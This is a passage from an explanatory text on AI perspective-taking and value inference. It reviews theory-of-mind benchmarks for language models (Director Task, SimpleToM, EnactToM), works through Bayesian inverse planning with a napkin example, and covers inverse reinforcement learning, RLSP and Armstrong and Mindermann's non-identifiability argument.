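Newer models can usually say what another person sees, but whether they act on it is disputed. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Director Task with coloured blocks on a table. In each of 12 scenes, a partition hid one block from the director, who then asked for a block. For example, the director might ask for the largest block when the hidden one was the largest on the table. The models were right 71.3% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see, but 12.0% of the time when asked in a separate prompt which block to move. In answer to the second question, they picked the hidden block 77.8% of the time. Seven of the nine models never moved the right block, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did.

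Poor vision did not cause the failures, because all seven of the models that the researchers retested picked the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes once the partition was removed or the director moved to the model's side. Most of them seem to have known the director's view but failed to use it. Adults show a similar gap, which Zhang estimates from two earlier studies at about 44 percentage points, compared with 59 for the models.

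Researchers often ask a model, in a single prompt, what another person can see and what action the model will take. If the model describes the person's view correctly but chooses the wrong action, they conclude that it failed to use that perspective. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) challenge this method in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, because it assumes that the question about the person's view doesn't affect the model's action. They tested that assumption by running the same scenes with and without the question.

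A partition hid the largest of three or four numbered blocks from the director, who said "move the largest block". The model had to give the number of the block it would move. Each model responded to each of 160 scenes five times, giving 800 replies per version. The table gives the percentage of replies that chose the hidden block. For the last column, the prompt had an added sentence saying that the director doesn't know about blocks the director can't see and refers only to those the director can see.

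| Model | Asked only for the move | Asked first what the director sees | Asked first, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 2.5 |
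| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.1 |

Asking the six GPT models what the director could see raised their share of wrong choices by 12 to 88 percentage points, although they mostly answered that question correctly. The researchers found no clear change for Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer.

Several controls help to explain this. A neutral first question, about how many blocks were on the table, changed the GPT models' choices by at most 5.4 points. Asking which block the director *meant*, instead of which one the model would move, nearly removed the effect, so the models could still take the director's view into account. Guo and colleagues think that after answering a first question about the director's view, a model interprets a question about its own move as one about its own view. People do something similar in surveys. If an interviewer introduces two questions together, first about their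 relationship and then about their life as a whole, they tend to leave the relationship out of the second answer.

Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning fits this account. The model interpreted "the largest block" as the largest in its own view in 39% of replies when it had first answered the question about the director, and in 12% when it had not. In 318 of its 334 wrong choices after the question, the reasoning treated the chosen block as hidden from the director. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but the GPT models, which return no reasoning, responded to wording in much the same way. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" lowered their rate of wrong choices by 12 to 76 percentage points.

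With the added sentence, fewer than 1% of replies correctly reported what the director could see yet chose the hidden block. Muse Glimmer still chose that block fairly often, but only when it had wrongly listed the block as visible to the director. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, didn't need the sentence, as it chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even after the question about the director's view.

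All this weakens but doesn't refute the conclusion that models know a perspective without using it. When a model reports the perspective correctly but makes the wrong move, the test itself may have caused the mismatch, and researchers can't tell unless they also ask for the move alone. Zhang's prompt asked only for the move, and just 12.0% of moves were correct, so a preceding question cannot have caused that result. In the same experiment, asking first what the director saw raised correct moves to 59.3%, the opposite of Guo's result.

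GPT-5.5 got none of Zhang's 12 scenes right when asked only for the move, but it chose correctly in 93% of its replies on Guo's test. Zhang ran the main test without step-by-step reasoning, while Guo let the models reason, which may explain much of the difference. The tests also used different labels and wording. A score that can change from 0 to 93% between two versions of one task is weak evidence of a fixed ability in the model.

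The version with the added sentence is also the fairest comparison with people, since the human participants learn from the procedure which objects to consider. In that version, the six GPT models moved the right block in 53% to 96% of replies. In most of their mistakes, they moved the visible block with the largest number painted on it, which is a misunderstanding of "largest" unrelated to the director.

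### From seeing to believing

The added sentence won't always be true in a home. The woman may have put the napkin behind the fruit bowl herself, in which case "everything" includes it even though she can't see it. People often talk about things they can't see. To understand her, the robot has to consider what she knows as well as what she sees now.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. The researchers started with 3,600 candidates and kept a story only if three annotators agreed that every part of it was valid. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would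 score 50%.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always recognised that Mary couldn't know about the mould, but often still predicted that she would report it. This is an egocentric error about knowledge rather than sight, because the model attributes to Mary what it has just read. A robot that has read the number on the napkin might make the same mistake about the woman.

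Guo's objection doesn't apply to these scores, because Gu and colleagues asked the questions separately. When they reminded a model of its own answer about what Mary knows, it did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting what people would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging whether their behaviour was reasonable. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on judging behaviour. A general instruction to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without taking into account that he didn't know about the snake.

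The scores for "reasonable" are harder to interpret because the word is ambiguous. A model's answer that it was unreasonable to buy mouldy chips may mean only that the purchase turned out badly. Questions about what Mary will do avoid this ambiguity and are closer to what a robot needs. GPT-5, from August 2025, the newest model in the study, got about a third of them wrong.

### Acting on what others know

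Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, moved the test into a simulated house, where two or more AI agents have to move objects and open or close furniture together. Each agent has private information, can't enter some rooms and may send only a few messages. They write *K<sub>a</sub>*(φ) for "agent *a* knows φ". In the napkin example, if φ is "there is a number on the napkin", the robot needs to find out whether *K*<sub>woman</sub>(φ) is true. Some tasks nest these expressions three deep, so that one agent must know that a second knows that a third knows something.

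On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Averaged over single attempts, they completed the task about 5% of the time and correctly answered 45.0% of questions about what their partners knew. The gap is large, but the researchers had generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed, so the low scores partly reflect how the tasks were made.

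On the standard tasks, the gap between answering questions and completing tasks disappears or reverses for the better models. Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of tasks and answered 27.5% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. The sample also seems to be smaller than stated. Each half is supposed to contain 150 tasks, but a result such as 12.5% is impossible with 150 tasks, while all the overall percentages are possible with 40.

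Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that agents could complete it when everybody had all the information, so the failures came mostly from poor communication. In one case, an agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged in but worked on its own chores for 15 turns before saying so. By then its partners had guessed, put the frame on the wrong cabinet and used up their messages. The researchers examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to breakdowns of this general kind. The agents were working with other agents, so the results may not apply exactly to a robot working with a person. Still, a robot that sees the number and says nothing while the woman looks for it would be making much the same mistake.

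### Ability, wording or test

In the Rotating Figure Task, the older models probably did lack the ability. The questions were plain, an arrow showed where the person was looking, and accuracy on the hardest questions fell as the angle grew, as it would if the models were failing at rotation. None of the studies above tested the newest models for this weakness, so it is unclear whether they still have it. If the robot's sensors locate the woman's head, an engineer could use ordinary code to work out her view and give it to the model as text, instead of relying on the model to work it out.

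That would not be enough by itself. In one version of their test, Guo and colleagues told four models which blocks the director could see instead of asking them. GPT-6 Sol then chose the hidden block 21 points more often than it did with no information. The other three did not get worse, and Qwen3.8-27B improved. Much of the difficulty in the Director Task therefore lies in interpreting the request, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score shows that a model can do this correctly without help. That result comes from one kind of scene and one English phrase. In FlipSet, the most likely problem is the test itself.

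SimpleToM and EnactToM point to a difficulty that better wording in a laboratory won't remove, because nobody in a kitchen reminds the robot to check what the woman knows. It has to do this unprompted, for each object, before it acts. Keeping a separate record of her beliefs, as Leonardo did, would be one way to make sure that it does. But even if the record correctly shows that she has never seen the number, it doesn't show whether she would want to keep it. To judge that, the robot needs other evidence, such as what she has done with scraps of paper before.

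## How can a robot infer what a person values from what the person does?

Suppose that earlier in the evening, the robot watched the woman pick up a napkin with writing on it, walk past the bin and put it on a shelf. Now the robot is tidying the shelf. Most people who saw this would guess she wanted to keep the napkin. But she may have been thinking about the coffee, so the robot has to decide how much weight to give one small act.

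Planning starts from what a person wants and works out what she will do. Inverse planning starts from what she did and works out what she probably wants:

1. List candidate reward functions, each a guess about what she wants, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each candidate, calculate how likely she would be to act as she did if that candidate were true.
3. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the candidates that made her act likely and lower the others.

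If θ is a candidate reward function, *s* the situation and *a* her action, Bayes' rule is

$$P(\theta \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid s, \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The second step needs a model of how people choose. If the robot assumed that she always takes the best action, a single slip would rule out the true candidate for good. Researchers therefore usually assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that she picks better actions exponentially more often:

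$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a')\right)}$$

As in Turner's penalty, *Q<sub>θ</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action *a* and plans well afterwards, here with θ as her reward function. The sum includes every action *a′* available to her, so the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If β = 0, she acts at random, and the robot can learn nothing about her values from her behaviour. If one action's *Q<sub>θ</sub>* is higher than another's by 1, she is 2.7 times as likely to choose it when β = 1, and 20 times as likely when β = 3. In this model, she is therefore less likely to make a mistake the more reward it would lose her.

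### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which presents three algorithms for inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that behaviour is optimal. Two of the algorithms require a full description of what the person would do in every possible state. The third is more realistic and needs only a limited number of observed sequences of actions.

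All three face a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is then worse than another. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but later proofs show that behaviour alone cannot determine which reward function is correct.

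For some purposes the robot doesn't need the right reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. This is good enough for a robot that only has to load the dishwasher the way the woman does, but it helps less with an object the robot has never seen her handle.

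According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the behaviour is roughly optimal, while Bayesian inverse planning treats the behaviour as the output of an imperfect planner and infers the intention behind it. The two approaches overlap a good deal. The Bayesian one suits the napkin example because it gives the robot a probability for each candidate, and so a measure of how unsure it should be.

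### The napkin on the shelf

Suppose the robot considers only two candidates. Either the number matters to the woman, or the napkin is rubbish to her. Hardly any used napkins are worth keeping, so the robot gives the first candidate a prior of 0.05. If the number matters, *Q* is 3 for the shelf and 0 for the bin. If the napkin is rubbish, *Q* is 0 for the shelf, where it is clutter, and 1 for the bin. With β = 1, the chance that she chooses the shelf is

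$$P(\text{shelf} \mid \text{matters}) = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{0}} \approx 0.95, \qquad P(\text{shelf} \mid \text{rubbish}) = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{1}} \approx 0.27$$

Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{matters} \mid \text{shelf}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.27} \approx 0.16$$

Her act has tripled the probability that the number matters, but the napkin is still probably rubbish, because somebody with β = 1 leaves rubbish on the shelf more than a quarter of the time.

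With β = 3 she would do that only about one time in 21, so the same act is much stronger evidence:

| | Number matters | Rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Chance of choosing the shelf, β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Posterior, β = 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Chance of choosing the shelf, β = 3 | 0.9999 | 0.047 |
| Posterior, β = 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The difference affects what the robot should do. If the robot uses the same values for its own choice and *p* is the probability that the number matters, leaving the napkin is worth 3*p* and binning it is worth 1 − *p*. It should therefore leave the napkin if *p* is above 0.25. The robot bins the napkin with β = 1 and leaves it with β = 3.

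So the robot needs to know how careful she is, which it could estimate from things that are rubbish to almost anybody, such as empty crisp packets. If she leaves one packet in four on the shelf, β is about 1, provided a packet on the shelf bothers her as much as a napkin there. The robot could also wait for more evidence. If she later moved the napkin from the shelf to a drawer, with the bin just as close and the same values at stake, the probability would rise to 0.40 even with β = 1.

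### How people judge a stranger's goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. In their first experiment, which used 99 animations, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien on its way to one of the goals. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

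In some of the mazes, the wall in the alien's way had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the alien went round the wall instead, people thought B was less likely to be its goal. Inverse planning gives the same answer, because an alien heading for B would have saved several steps by using the gap.

The best model allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model in which the alien had one fixed goal reached only 0.82. That model could treat a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β. A robot that considers too few candidates might similarly mistake a deliberate act for carelessness.

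The figure of 0.97 is less impressive given that a crude rule reached 0.96 by assuming the alien's goal is whatever it has just moved towards. Inverse planning and the crude rule differed mainly in a few animations where the alien's latest step fitted A and B equally well but its earlier path fitted A better. In these, people sometimes rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts, while the crude rule makes them about equally likely. In a second experiment, people judged afterwards which goal the alien had at an earlier point, and the gap was slightly wider, with 0.95 for inverse planning and 0.91 for the crude rule.

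These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy about real wishes, since the aliens had none. Agreement is still a sensible target for a robot that should judge as most people would. But the results don't provide one value of β to build into the robot. The value that best matched people's ratings was 2.0 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, though the animations were nearly the same. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have caused the difference, because in the second experiment they told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go.

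### If she never saw the writing

The napkin calculation assumed that the woman saw the number. Suppose instead that a guest wrote it and she picked up the napkin with the blank side towards her. She would have treated it as an ordinary napkin whether or not the number would matter to her. The chance of her choosing the shelf is the same for both candidates, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and the posterior stays at 0.05, whatever β is.

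Usually the robot won't be certain what she saw. Suppose it gives her an even chance of having seen the writing, independently of whether the number matters, and that β = 3. There are now four possibilities, and the robot has to update all of them. The table gives the probability of each before and after she puts the napkin on the shelf:

| | She saw the writing | She did not |
|---|---|---|
| Number matters | 0.025 → 0.35 | 0.025 → 0.02 |
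| Rubbish | 0.475 → 0.32 | 0.475 → 0.32 |

The top row adds up to 0.37, so the robot should leave the napkin where it is. The left column adds up to 0.67, so the robot should also be more confident than before that she saw the writing. A person who has seen a phone number has a reason to walk past the bin, which makes her act evidence about both what she saw and what she values. If the robot had first settled on whether she saw the writing, it would have ended up with either 0.53 or 0.05 instead of 0.37, and neither would reflect its actual uncertainty.

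*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that makes this kind of joint inference and compares it with people. In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

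People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. To explain his walk, they have to infer both a desire for something that isn't in the scene and a false belief about where it is.

For a single step, the model works as follows. Let *b*<sub>0</sub> be the student's belief before he looks, *o* what he sees, *b*<sub>1</sub> his belief afterwards, *d* his desires, *s* the situation and *a* his action:

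$$P(b_0, b_1, d, o, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, d)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid s)\; P(b_0, d, s)$$

From right to left, the factors are the prior, the chance that he sees *o* from where he stands, how seeing it changes his belief, and the Boltzmann formula for how he then acts on his beliefs and desires. The factor *P*(*o* | *s*) is the line-of-sight calculation a robot needs for Level 1 perspective-taking, and in this model it is one part of a larger inference about what he wants.

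Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 scenarios of this kind. The table gives the correlation of each model's predictions with their average ratings:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes he knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only cues from his movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

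The second row matters most for the robot. A model that assumes the student has complete knowledge can't predict what people think he believed. It is also worse at predicting what people think he wanted, because his walk makes no sense if he already knows that the Mexican truck is absent.

The movement cues matched the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers fitted ten weights to people's answers, and the predictions fell mostly into two clusters. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no rational person would have behaved as the student did, so the test doesn't show how well the model handles irrational behaviour.

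In a second experiment, participants couldn't see the food carts and had to work out where they were from the path of somebody who could. The joint model again had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers, compared with 0.63 for the version that assumes complete knowledge. A household robot could learn about things it can't see by watching people in the same way. If the woman glances behind the fruit bowl and then reaches there, the robot can infer that something she wants is behind it.

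### What an unbroken vase shows

So far the robot has watched somebody act, but people also leave evidence behind. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger note in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* that we infer from a chewed pencil that somebody was anxious, or from an open door that they left in a hurry.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to robots in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They argue that when a robot arrives in a home, the home is "already optimized for what humans want". If an intact vase stands in the middle of a busy room, people have presumably been walking round it because they don't want to break it. Krakovna suggested this kind of inference to Armstrong when she said that a robot could learn some preferences from the state in which people leave things.

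An unbroken vase is stronger evidence that a person cares about it when there have been more chances to break it. Suppose somebody who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on one crossing in ten, and somebody who does care breaks it on one in a thousand. The vase has a 4% chance of surviving 30 crossings if the person doesn't care and a 97% chance if the person does. If the robot began with even odds and the vase survives all 30, the robot should be about 96% sure that the person cares. If the vase has survived only one crossing, the robot should be only 53% sure.

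Shah and colleagues' algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It describes each state by features, such as the number of broken vases or whether the agent is standing on a carpet, and θ gives each feature a weight. The robot never sees what the resident, Alice, did before it arrived, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state *s*<sub>0</sub>:

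$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here τ is one possible past, a sequence of states and actions. To find its probability, the algorithm multiplies the Boltzmann probability of each of Alice's actions by the probability that the action had the result it did. It then adjusts the weights step by step to make the present state as probable as possible, while a prior keeps them from growing too large. Finally, it adds the inferred weights to those of the task that Alice has set:

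$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

λ sets how heavily the stated task is weighted relative to the inferred preferences. The researchers tuned it for each method they compared. One method penalised any change in the features, and another was a version of relative reachability that compares the world with how it would be if the robot had done nothing.

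| Small simulated world | Stated task only | Penalise any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | failed | passed | passed | passed |
| Moving toy train that the robot could crush | failed | failed | passed | passed |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | failed | failed | failed | passed |
| Train needs a battery, and the task says so | passed | partly | partly | passed |
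| Train needs a battery, and the task doesn't say so | failed | failed | failed | passed |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | failed | passed | passed | failed |

In the toy train example, the robot that penalised any change crushed the train at once so that it would stay in the same place. RLSP inferred that Alice avoids stepping on the train, because it would be unlikely to be intact otherwise, and treated its exact position as no evidence of what she values. In the apple world, RLSP inferred from the two apples already in the basket that she wanted more there. An impact measure can't do this, because it only discourages change.

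In the battery worlds, RLSP behaved correctly but inferred Alice's values partly wrong. The train was running and one of the two batteries was gone. From that one state, it is almost impossible to tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or disliked batteries, so the algorithm inferred both. This did no harm in the test, but a robot with the same weights in a different room might throw out the spare batteries.

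The failure with the far-away vase follows from the method. Alice would never have passed that vase on her way to her goal, so its survival was no evidence of whether she valued it, and the robot walked straight through it. The robot did avoid the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then had to consider pasts in which she would have passed the vase, so the vase's survival counted as evidence.

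RLSP also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, hardly anything she could have done points to a particular preference. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, since the vase has apparently survived even longer. But it may miss things she wants done, because if she has picked only two apples in 100 steps, for example, the robot will infer that she doesn't care much about apples.

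Shah and colleagues describe their assumptions as unrealistic. The robot must know how its world works, the designers must supply the features by hand, and the world must be small enough to list every state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxes the last assumption by learning to simulate backwards from the present state, so the robot can sample likely pasts instead of adding up all of them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) suggests the more direct approach of treating the state of the room as a choice. If a paved path and a carpet lead to the same place and nobody has walked on the carpet, the residents have in effect chosen a room with a clean carpet.

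A harder problem is that people don't always get round to making their homes the way they want them. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Similarly, the five napkins are on the woman's table because dinner has just ended, and a robot that took this as a preference would leave them all there. But if four are crumpled and the fifth lies flat under a candlestick, that difference may be better evidence of a preference, because somebody has taken the trouble to keep the fifth there.

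The shelves also become weaker evidence of what the person values as the robot tidies them. After a month, much of the arrangement will reflect the robot's own decisions, so it has to keep a record of which objects it moved.

### Inferring goals during household help

Recent systems use language models to make inverse planning work in larger settings. This had been difficult because researchers usually kept the list of candidate goals short or limited it to simple ones, and because planning separately for each candidate while the person keeps acting takes a lot of computation.

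Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to produce several guesses about a person's goal, each with a probability. Nobody has to label the correct goals. Instead, training rewards the model according to this score:

$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\left[P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\, P(m_i)\right] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is one guess and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gives it. *P*(*m<sub>i</sub>*) is the prior, and *P*(*a*<sub>1:*t*</sub> | *m<sub>i</sub>*, *s*<sub>1:*t*</sub>) is the likelihood of everything the person has done so far. In the household tests, a language model estimates both. The last term rewards the model for spreading its probability over several guesses. For a given set of guesses, the score is highest when the *q<sub>i</sub>* equal the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give, so the model learns to approximate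 these probabilities without calculating them each time.

The household test takes place in a simulated flat, where a helper watches somebody begin a task, such as setting the table, and tries to speed it up by fetching what they will need. The table gives the average speedup:

| Model that infers the goal | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random guess | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
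| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with MindZero | 19.1% |

The large models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning because the helper works in real time. Their makers have since released stronger models. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up.

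Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When the helper could consider only one guess at a time, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%, because it committed to a guess too early. Without the term that rewards spreading probability across guesses, the speedup fell to 5.2%. Removing the prior reduced it only to 17.0%, but the prior is the only part of the method that treats some guesses as implausible even though they fit the person's actions. For example, the guess that the person wants every object in the flat makes almost any action look likely.

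Twelve people then played the person in the simulator. Their speedup was 19.7% with the trained model, 2.6% with the untrained model and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

*HINT-Plan* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to infer a person's goal from fixed-camera images of a simulated home. The system infers only the state of the home the person is trying to bring about, without predicting each movement. It then makes a joint plan in which the robot and the person don't need the same object at the same moment. Across six human activities, four homes and two kinds of robot task, 69.71% of the joint plans succeeded. The figure was 99.60% when the system had both the person's goal and the robot's own goal right, so nearly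 all the failures came from getting a goal wrong rather than from the planning.

Both systems infer what a person is doing at the moment, which is easier than inferring what she values. Someone setting the table for four reveals this within a few minutes, because each plate she fetches is further evidence. In the napkin case, the robot sees at most one act from which to infer her values.

Liu and colleagues also assume that the person cooperates and has complete knowledge of the home. The second assumption failed in the example of the student and the food trucks. With β = 3, a robot that assumed the woman had complete knowledge would estimate a 0.53 probability that the number matters, even if she had only ever seen the blank side of the napkin.

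## Does behaviour determine a person's value function?

Suppose the woman throws the napkin with the phone number into the bin at nine, and at ten the robot sees her searching the bin. Her two actions fit several explanations. Most people would conclude that she wanted the number and had thrown it away by mistake. But she may have been glad to get rid of it at nine and changed her mind by ten, or she may enjoy going through bins.

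Inverse planning deals with such cases by assuming a model of how people choose, usually Boltzmann rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a robot could infer without one. They describe a person by two things, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is the process that turns *R* into behaviour, including all her biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy π, a complete account of what she would do in every situation:

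$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann make the robot's task as easy as possible by assuming it knows the person's policy, π, exactly. It can then predict everything she will do, so watching her longer would teach it nothing. It still can't tell what she wants, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this in one line, they choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

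Ng and Russell's degeneracy problem was milder, because a robot that can assume the woman plans well can narrow down her reward function by watching her in enough different environments. If the robot knows nothing about how well she plans, even a complete record of her behaviour is compatible with every reward function. Whatever the robot then does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

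### Three degenerate readings

Some of the pairs that fit her behaviour are absurd but very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. The first uses a reward function that gives her a point for doing whatever she in fact does:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces her behaviour, and she counts as perfectly rational. The second pair reverses both parts. Her reward function is −*R<sub>π</sub>*, and her planner always picks the worst action. In the third, her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner ignores it and produces π anyway. Here they are beside the ordinary reading of the napkin example:

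| Reading | What she wants | How she plans | What a robot would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To have the number | Well, apart from one lapse | Save the next napkin |
| Reward for whatever she did | To bin the napkin at nine and search the bin at ten | Perfectly | Help her bin the next napkin, then help her look for it |
| Negated reward | To do anything except those two things | As badly as possible | Stop her binning the napkin, and stop her looking for it |
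| Empty reward | Nothing | By fixed routine | Nothing in particular |

All four readings predict exactly the same behaviour. The robot has to choose between them because it means to act on the second column.

### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

Many theories fit any set of scientific observations too, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this principle, Occam's razor, would rescue the robot. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. The argument has three steps:

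1. Any pair that fits her behaviour yields π almost for free, because a program only has to apply *p* to *R*. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than π.
2. Given π, a few more lines of code produce each degenerate pair. For *R<sub>π</sub>*, for example, the program only has to check whether an action matches π.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.

The ordinary reading can also be reversed. If the negative of a planner *p* is defined by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the program. In the reversed reading, she wants to lose the number and is bad at losing it, so a robot that accepted this reading would burn the napkin for her.

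These steps show that the degenerate pairs are simple, but not that the ordinary pair is more complex. Suppose the ordinary pair were the shortest of all, at a million bits, and a degenerate one needed 100 more. The lengths would be almost equal, but the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. Occam's razor would therefore favour the ordinary pair, and the robot would consider the degenerate one 2<sup>100</sup> times less likely.

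Armstrong and Mindermann offer only a conjecture, and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. The ordinary pair has to specify the size of each of the person's biases. In one experiment, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include such effects and count them as errors, but not count paying more for better chocolate as an error. Views of what is rational also differ between cultures, and an argument can change a person's own view. So the ordinary pair seems to contain information that π alone does not supply.

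A sceptic can answer that physics has much the same problem. A degenerate theory could put the whole history of the universe into the starting conditions and have no laws at all, yet few people think this makes Occam's razor useless in science. The shortest program for the woman's behaviour might also have to simulate her wanting things and planning for them, though nobody has shown whether it would. If it did, the ordinary pair would add hardly anything to its length.

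The mirror image, in which both the reward function and the planner are negated, is harder to dismiss. A physical theory with two cancelling minus signs makes the same predictions as the original, so a physicist can use either. The robot, however, takes only the reward function from the pair and optimises it with its own planner. Nothing then cancels the minus sign in the reward function, and the robot does the opposite of what the person wants. The two minus signs may add only a few bits to the description, and such a small difference is a poor safeguard against this error.

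Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously help. If running time counts as well as length, the planner that ignores an empty reward is still about as fast as the behaviour itself, so it still counts as simple. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat, and she calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, although their reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read her reasoning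 as a program could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they knew which parts of the program represented each.

### Assumptions that people share

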